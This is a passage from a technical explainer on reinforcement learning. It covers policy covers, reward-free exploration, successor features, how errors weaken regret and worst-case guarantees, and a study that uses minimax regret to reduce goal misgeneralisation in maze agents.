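Recent work keeps a continuous family of policies instead of a finite set. *From Parameters to Behaviors* (2025) learns a compressed policy space without a reward, then fine-tunes once a reward is available. *Unsupervised Behavioral Compression* (2026) describes an earlier method by Tenedini and colleagues that generates many neural networks with random weights, keeps those that choose the most varied actions, and then learns a mapping from short codes to full sets of network weights. Its own method compares policies by the states they visit instead of the actions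 they choose.

An agent can use a code to describe many policies without storing each one. In the ten-turn tree, for example, ten binary digits specify any of the 1,024 routes. But the agent still has to find a good code after the reward is revealed.

### Policy covers

A *policy cover* is a set of policies designed to collect data, so none of them needs to earn much reward. For each state the agent can reach at a given step, some policy in the cover reaches it at that step with probability at least α times the highest that any policy could achieve.

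Covering the states can take far fewer policies than being near-optimal for every reward. In the 100-room example, every policy passes through every room, so any single policy covers the states perfectly. But a set that contains, for every reward, a policy within 0.25 of optimal needs at least 268,000 policies.

In a problem with S states, a cover never needs more than S policies per step, because it can contain the best policy for reaching each state. *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* (2025) analyses an algorithm that learns approximate covers within this limit. S policies may still be too many when the problem has many states.

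*Efficient Model-Free Exploration in Low-Rank MDPs* (Mhammedi, Block and colleagues, 2023) shows that d policies per step are enough. The dynamics have the same form as in a linear decision process, so the probability that a policy reaches a state at the next step is the dot product of the policy's average features at the current step and a vector for that state. Here, though, the agent has to learn the features.

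Suppose we choose d policies so that the average features of any other policy are a weighted sum of theirs, with weights between −C and C. (Their feature vectors form a barycentric spanner.) The probability that any policy reaches a given state is then at most C times the sum of the chosen policies' probabilities of reaching it. At least one chosen policy therefore reaches the state with at least 1/(dC) times the highest possible probability. The paper's lemma guarantees half this fraction, α = 1/(2dC), to allow for approximation errors. With ten features (d = 10) and C = 2, α is 1/40.

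With ten features and ten steps, such a cover has about 100 policies, compared with 10⁴⁴⁰ in Qiao and Wang's set. The cover is smaller because most of the work of finding a good policy happens after the reward arrives. The agent can use the cover to reach the states at the last step, learn which actions are best there, and repeat this for each earlier step back to the first.

Mhammedi and colleagues prove that the number of episodes this takes grows only polynomially with d, H, the number of actions and 1/ε. For very large problems, this is much better than exponential growth. But the bound for their full algorithm includes a factor of d¹³, which is ten trillion for ten features, so it doesn't show that the method is practical.

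### Storing data and planning later

With reward-free exploration, introduced in the first section, the agent needs to store only its data or a model built from it, not any policies. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that an engineer could train a robot arm for dozens of tasks without exploring again for each one, and that a regulator could check a deployed system against several safety criteria after data collection has ended.

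In the ten-turn tree, the agent only has to record where each of the 2,046 turns leads. For any reward on the leaves, it can then work backwards from the best leaf to the root. This also works for the reward with 0.49 on every right leaf, where GPI with the random policy failed. For the 100 rooms, a model with 200 entries replaces the 268,000 policies.

The agent needs more data when transitions are random and it has to estimate them. The factor S²A in the first section's bound is the number of transition probabilities in a model with S states and A actions. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) proves a tight lower bound, which closes the gap left by earlier lower bounds.

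In linear decision processes, Qiao and Wang's algorithm needs on the order of d²H⁵/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, when ε is small enough. With ten features (d), ten steps (H) and ε = 0.1, this is a billion episodes before constant factors. The number of episodes grows with the square of the number of features, whereas the set of near-optimal policies grows exponentially. Any algorithm needs at least on the order of d²H²/ε² episodes, so the dependence on d and ε is the best possible.

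Qiao and Wang also limit how often the agent changes its exploration policy. Their algorithm uses one exploration policy for each step of the episode, and each can be a random mixture. The computation is much less practical, because they acknowledge that finding these policies is inefficient in general, and their planning method estimates the value of every policy in the huge finite set.

Developers who can list the possible rewards need less data. Qiao and Wang cite an earlier algorithm for N tasks that needs on the order of SAH⁵·log N/ε² episodes, which replaces one factor of S in S²AH⁵/ε² with log N. For 1,000 states and a million possible rewards, log N is about 14, so the leading term is about 70 times smaller.

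Ridel and Cohen call exploration for a small finite class of rewards *reward-agnostic* exploration. An earlier method needed as few episodes as possible only when ε was very small. Their algorithm greatly relaxes this restriction. It first learns how to explore by optimising a series of artificial rewards, then collects data to estimate the dynamics.

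## What each guarantee protects against

The guarantees for an ε-optimal set and for a set with a good worst-case value hold only if the reward belongs to the assumed class, the agent reads it correctly, and the environment stays the same. Small errors weaken the guarantees by amounts we can calculate.

Suppose returns are multiplied by 1 − γ, so that a policy's value is an average reward per step. The features are indicators for clusters of states, and weight vectors have length at most 1. No return vector is then longer than 1, and no two are more than √2 apart. The last column gives the rise in regret, then the fall in worst-case value:

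| Error | Largest regret rises by at most | Worst-case value falls by at most | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward differs from the linear formula by up to η per step | 2η | η | η = 0.01: 0.02 and 0.01 |
| The weight vector is wrong by up to δ | δ × diameter of the achievable region | δ × length of the longest stored return vector | δ = 0.05: 0.071 and 0.05 |
| Each stored return vector is wrong by up to κ | 2κ | 2κ | κ = 0.01: 0.02 and 0.02 |

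The errors add up. If all three occur together, a set with ε = 0.05 can have a regret of up to 0.161.

### Rewards that the features can't express

Changing the reward by at most η at every step changes a policy's average reward by at most η. The best policy for the true reward may gain η while the agent's policy loses η, so regret can rise by up to 2η. The worst-case value falls by at most η because it doesn't depend on what other policies earn.

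If the true reward is 0.3 higher than the formula at every step, every policy gains 0.3 and regret doesn't change. We can therefore subtract a constant from the error before measuring η when we bound regret. An error that always lies between 0.29 and 0.31 adds at most 0.02 to regret.

When the formula fits the reward badly, the guarantee can become useless. Suppose the only feature is a room's temperature, scaled from 0 to 1. A heating system that stores one policy for the coldest setting and one for the hottest has zero regret for every linear reward. But if the occupant's reward is 1 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls steadily to 0 at both extremes, the best linear fit is a constant 0.5, so η = 0.5. Both stored policies earn 0 and the optimal policy earns 1, so the regret is 1, which equals the bound of 2η.

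*Successor Feature Representations* (Reinke, 2021) extends the scoring method to rewards like this one. The agent learns how often each feature value occurs, discounted over time, instead of only the expected total, so it can score a stored policy on any function of the features. In the example, it would correctly score both heating policies at 0 but still need a policy for the middle of the range.

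*Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2019) also shows that performance guarantees are possible for rewards outside the features' span. For these guarantees to be useful, the developer has to choose features that capture most of the reward.

### Which features leave out the least

Features learned on one task may not suit others. *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) found that transferring learned features improved performance substantially, but the features depended on the policy the agent had been learning.

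Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, derives the features that give the best average performance on rewards they can't fully express. The agent fits each new reward as closely as it can with d features. It then adjusts a reference policy, such as the one that collected its data, towards actions with higher estimated values, while a penalty of strength T keeps the new policy close to the reference.

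Ollivier proves that when T is large, the loss from an imperfect fit is approximately:

(mean squared error in the advantages) / (2T(1 − γ))

An action's *advantage* is how much better it is than the reference policy's average choice in the same state. With T = 10, γ = 0.9 and a typical error of 0.2, the loss is about 0.02. An error that raises the value of every action in a state equally causes no loss, because the agent still ranks the actions correctly.

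The analysis covers three kinds of random reward: independent noise at every state-action pair, a single random goal, and several rewards of random size and sign at random places. The best features for all three are the reward functions that produce the largest advantages for their size.

In a deterministic environment with γ near 1, these features vary slowly across the environment, so they capture roughly where the rewards are. With γ near 0, they capture differences between actions in the same state.

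Ollivier also shows that developers can't find good features by minimising the Bellman error, which measures how far estimated values depart from the recursion that links one step to the next. For the first two kinds of reward, the error's average squared size depends only on the number of independent features. In a problem with 36 state-action pairs, any two independent features give an average of 34, however useful they are.

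An earlier comparison, *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022), tested many ways of learning features. Two performed nearly as well as agents trained directly on each reward. One uses Laplacian eigenfunctions, slowly varying patterns in how the reference policy moves between states. The other, forward-backward representations, learns features from where different policies tend to go. Ollivier notes that, of the methods tested, these two come closest to the theoretical optimum.

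The theory concerns average performance, so it doesn't limit η for the specific reward the agent is given. It also assumes that the agent stays close to the reference policy, and it doesn't provide an algorithm for learning the optimal features.

### Misjudged weights

Suppose the agent believes the weights are ŵ when they are really w, and the two differ by at most δ. It picks stored policy i, while the best policy for w has return vector ψ\*. Its regret is:

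w·(ψ\* − ψᵢ) = ŵ·(ψ\* − ψᵢ) + (w − ŵ)·(ψ\* − ψᵢ)

The first term is at most ε because policy i is near-optimal for ŵ. The second is at most δ times the distance between two achievable return vectors, so it is at most δ times the diameter of the region.

If the orchard robot has all five trips stored and estimates the apple weight as 0.42 when it is really 0.52, it brings back (4, 9), worth 6.4, instead of (8, 6), worth 7.04. Its regret is 0.64. Here δ is 0.141 and the diameter is 14.1, so the bound on its regret is 2. If only the apple trip and the pear trip existed, an error of 0.1 in the apple weight could cause a regret of almost exactly 2.

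If the set contains only one policy, misjudging the reward weights doesn't hurt the agent's performance, because it would run the same policy anyway. With more policies, the agent can choose one that suits the reward, but if it misjudges the weights, it can choose one suited to the wrong reward.

Kim and colleagues give a version for percentage errors. If every weight is wrong by at most 10% and there is no penalty for deviating from a reference model, the policy chosen for the wrong weights earns at least 80% of the optimum. This requires the expected rewards to be non-negative. The paper states only the weaker condition that the optimal values are non-negative, which is not enough. Suppose one policy has expected rewards of 1 and −1 on two objectives, and another has 0 on both. If the true weights are (0.52, 0.48), the first policy is worth 0.04. With estimated weights of (0.49, 0.51),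 the agent picks the second policy and earns 0% of the optimum, although both estimates are within 10% of the true weights.

### Wrong estimates and poor training

As with errors in action values, if each return vector is off by at most κ, the policy the agent chooses is at most 2κ worse than the best policy in the set. If the developer calculated the worst-case value from the same estimates, the chosen policy's true value is at most κ below that worst-case value, because its estimated value was at least that high.

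Poor training is a bigger problem for the regret guarantee. A developer might calculate regret by comparing the stored policies with a policy trained for each test reward. If the trained policy falls 0.1 short of the optimum, a set with a measured regret of 0.05 may have a true regret of 0.15. Kim and colleagues add the training error to their tolerance in the same way. For language models, they suggest measuring regret against what the available fine-tuning procedure can achieve, since the true optimum is generally unavailable.

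The worst-case value doesn't need this benchmark, so a developer can calculate it however badly the policies were trained.

### Changes in the dynamics

Both guarantees depend on the stored return vectors, which describe one environment. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues assume that the dynamics stay the same when the reward changes. If the dynamics also change, neither guarantee holds.

A small change in the environment can greatly reduce a policy's value. Suppose a stored policy earns 1 at every step, and then the environment changes so that the policy has a 1% chance of breaking down permanently at each step. With γ = 0.99, its normalised value falls from 1 to about 0.50. Another policy might avoid the breakdowns and earn 0.95. The set didn't require this second policy before the change, but leaving it out now lowers the best available value by 0.45. With γ = 0.9, the same change would reduce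 the first policy's value by only 0.08, because rewards far in the future matter less.

Developers who can describe the possible environments in advance can include them when choosing the policies, as in the portfolios for rescue routes and drone flights. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) cites recent work by Bobrin and colleagues that extends forward-backward representations to changing dynamics.

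### If the agent never sees the reward

An agent with an ε-optimal set can't tell which policy to run unless it knows the reward. If it guesses in the four-outcome problem by always picking the first outcome, its value can be as low as −1 and its regret as high as 1.41.

The worst-case criterion does provide a rule. When the possible weights form a convex set, the agent can keep the full worst-case value without observing the reward by choosing randomly among the policies. Here, it draws each of the four policies with equal probability, and the worst-case value is −0.5.

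A developer with an ε-optimal set can also calculate such a mixture. The set's worst-case value is within ε of the best possible, so the worst-case value of its best mixture is too. But the developer would then be using the worst-case criterion to decide how to run a set chosen for low regret.

### Zero points and scales

Adding a constant to a task's reward or multiplying the reward by a positive number doesn't change which policies are best for that task, but either change can affect which policies a developer should keep.

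Take policies A and B from the two-task example, which earn 4 and 9 on task 1 and 2 and 1 on task 2, with optimal values of 10 and 2. Here is how each criterion chooses between them after a change to one task:

| Change | Worst-case values of A and B | Largest regrets of A and B | Worst-case choice | Minimax regret choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 and 1 | 6 and 1 | A | B |
| Add 8 to every value on task 2 | 4 and 9 | 6 and 1 | B | B |
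| Divide every value on task 1 by 10 | 0.4 and 0.9 | 0.6 and 1 | B | A |

Adding 8 makes task 1 the worst task for policy A, which reverses the worst-case choice. The addition raises the optimal value and each policy's value by the same amount, so regret doesn't change. Dividing by 10 changes the importance of task 1 relative to task 2, which reverses both choices.

The distance formulas give the same result for linear rewards. Adding a constant to a feature moves the whole achievable region, including the hull, without changing its shape. The distance from each achievable point to the hull stays the same, but the distance from the origin to the hull can change because the origin stays fixed.

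For example, the delivery robot's owner could measure time relative to the "detour" route, which takes 9 minutes indoors and 12 outdoors. The detour would then have the return vector (0, 0). Storing it alone would give the best possible worst-case value, 0, but its largest regret would still be 12.04.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step leaves regret unchanged only if the policy can't affect how long the episode lasts. In a maze that ends when the agent finds the exit, a positive constant rewards the agent for staying longer.

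Measuring regret as a percentage of the optimal value solves the scale problem, but the percentage depends on where zero is set. On task 2, policy B falls short of the optimal value by 1 out of 2, or 50%. Adding 8 to the value of every policy on that task changes this to 1 out of 10, or 10%. Kim and colleagues note that the percentage has no meaning when the optimal value is negative.

A developer could instead rescale every task so that its optimal value is 1. The worst-case value is then 1 minus the largest regret, so the two criteria always lead to the same choice, which is B in the two-task example. They can therefore lead to different choices only when optimal values differ between tasks. Rescaling removes this difference by treating every task as equally important, which may be wrong if one involves a minor inconvenience and another a serious injury.

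### Should unused policies affect the choice?

Minimax regret can be criticised because adding an option that the agent doesn't choose can change its choice between the others. Suppose it can store only one of these policies:

| Policy | Value on task 1 | Value on task 2 | Largest regret without R | Largest regret with R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Q | 4 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| R | 9 | 0 | – | 6 |

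Minimax regret selects Q when R is unavailable and P when R is available, although P and Q earn the same in both cases. The worst-case criterion selects Q either way.

We can reply that R is relevant because it shows that an agent can earn 9 on task 1, so Q's value of 4 falls further short of what is possible than it seemed. Regan and Boutilier consider this comparison an advantage because it ensures that no other policy can beat the chosen one by more than the minimax regret.

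This reply is convincing only if the developer would be willing to use R. If R is illegal or unsafe, the developer should exclude it when calculating the optimal value, because forgoing its reward shouldn't count as a missed opportunity. The choice can also change when better training produces a new policy, so the developer should recalculate regret after improving the training method.

### Near-optimal can still be bad

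An agent can have small regret and still do badly. If the best possible policy for a reward earns 0.06, the best policy in a set with ε = 0.05 may earn only 0.01. Choosing different policies could improve this by at most 0.05, so the rest of the shortfall comes from the environment or the task itself.

The agent can handle this case by calculating the value of its best stored policy once it learns the reward, and declining the task if that value is too low. A tolerance on regret doesn't include this rule, so the developer has to add it.

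The worst-case criterion is better when falling below a fixed level would be a disaster. Suppose a robot runs out of power if its value on either task is below 1.5. Policy A from the two-task example avoids this, but policy B, the minimax regret choice, falls below 1.5 on task 2.

The objection to the worst-case criterion is that every policy may do poorly in the worst case, as in Frozen Lake. Removing impossible tasks from the list helps, but a nearly impossible task can have the same effect.

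### Regret and the worst case in training

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) tests both criteria as ways of choosing training environments. The experiments train one policy instead of a set, and the environment varies while the intended reward stays the same. They therefore don't test how to choose a set, but they show what each criterion prioritizes.

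*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent remains capable in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. For example, a mouse trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is almost always in the top-left corner may instead learn to go to the corner. The two goals lead to different behaviour only in *distinguishing levels*, where the cheese is somewhere else.

If values range from 0 to 1 and 1% of training levels are distinguishing, always going to the corner lowers the average value by at most 0.01. Training for the highest average value may therefore leave this behaviour in place, even though it could fail almost completely in a deployment where the cheese is always elsewhere.

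Minimax regret doesn't allow this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's largest regret is within ε of the minimum, its average value is within ε of optimal for any mix of the same levels. A single policy can meet this guarantee because it observes the level and can behave differently in each one.

The experiments tested the idea in three kinds of 13 × 13 maze. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish, so the agent could learn to seek the dish. In the third, the agent used keys to open chests, and could learn to collect more keys than it needed. Each policy trained for 200 million steps, or 400 million in the mazes with keys and chests, and was tested on 256 levels, most of them distinguishing.

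The standard method drew training levels at random. In the first and third mazes, it learned the wrong goal unless about 10% of levels were distinguishing. In the second, the threshold was about 1%. The regret-based methods trained on a stored collection of 4,096 levels on which the policy's estimated regret was high. In the first maze, all the regret-based methods learned the right goal when only 1% of levels were distinguishing.

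The most advanced method, ACCEL, also edited levels to create similar ones. When the researchers gave it the exact optimal value of each level, it was robust in all three mazes at every non-zero share of distinguishing levels they tested, down to 0.001%. With no distinguishing levels, it succeeded only if its edits could create them.

Without exact optimal values, ACCEL did worse than the standard method on keys and chests. It estimated a level's optimal value from the highest return the agent had ever achieved there. Chests were rare in distinguishing levels and the agent seldom did well by chance, so this estimate was too low and ACCEL underestimated the regret. A developer who checks a set of policies against poorly trained alternatives faces the same problem.

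Abdel Sadek and colleagues then selected training levels for low value instead of high regret, so that training concentrated on the worst case. For most training mixes, the mouse couldn't reach the cheese in about 80% of the collected levels in the first maze, compared with 18% of the ordinary non-distinguishing levels. The agent could learn nothing from levels with unreachable cheese, and the resulting policies did badly even in ordinary levels.

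Minimax regret can have a similar problem if the policy can't observe which level it is in. Suppose two levels look identical, but the reward is on the left in one and on the right in the other. Any policy then has a regret of at least 0.5 in one of them. Once the largest regret is 0.5, reducing the regret in a third, easily recognised level from 0.5 to zero doesn't lower the maximum, so the agent has no incentive to do it.

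The same can happen when a developer chooses a fixed number of policies and one task keeps the largest regret high. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a refinement like that of Beukman and colleagues (2024), which minimises the largest regret first and then keeps reducing regret elsewhere.
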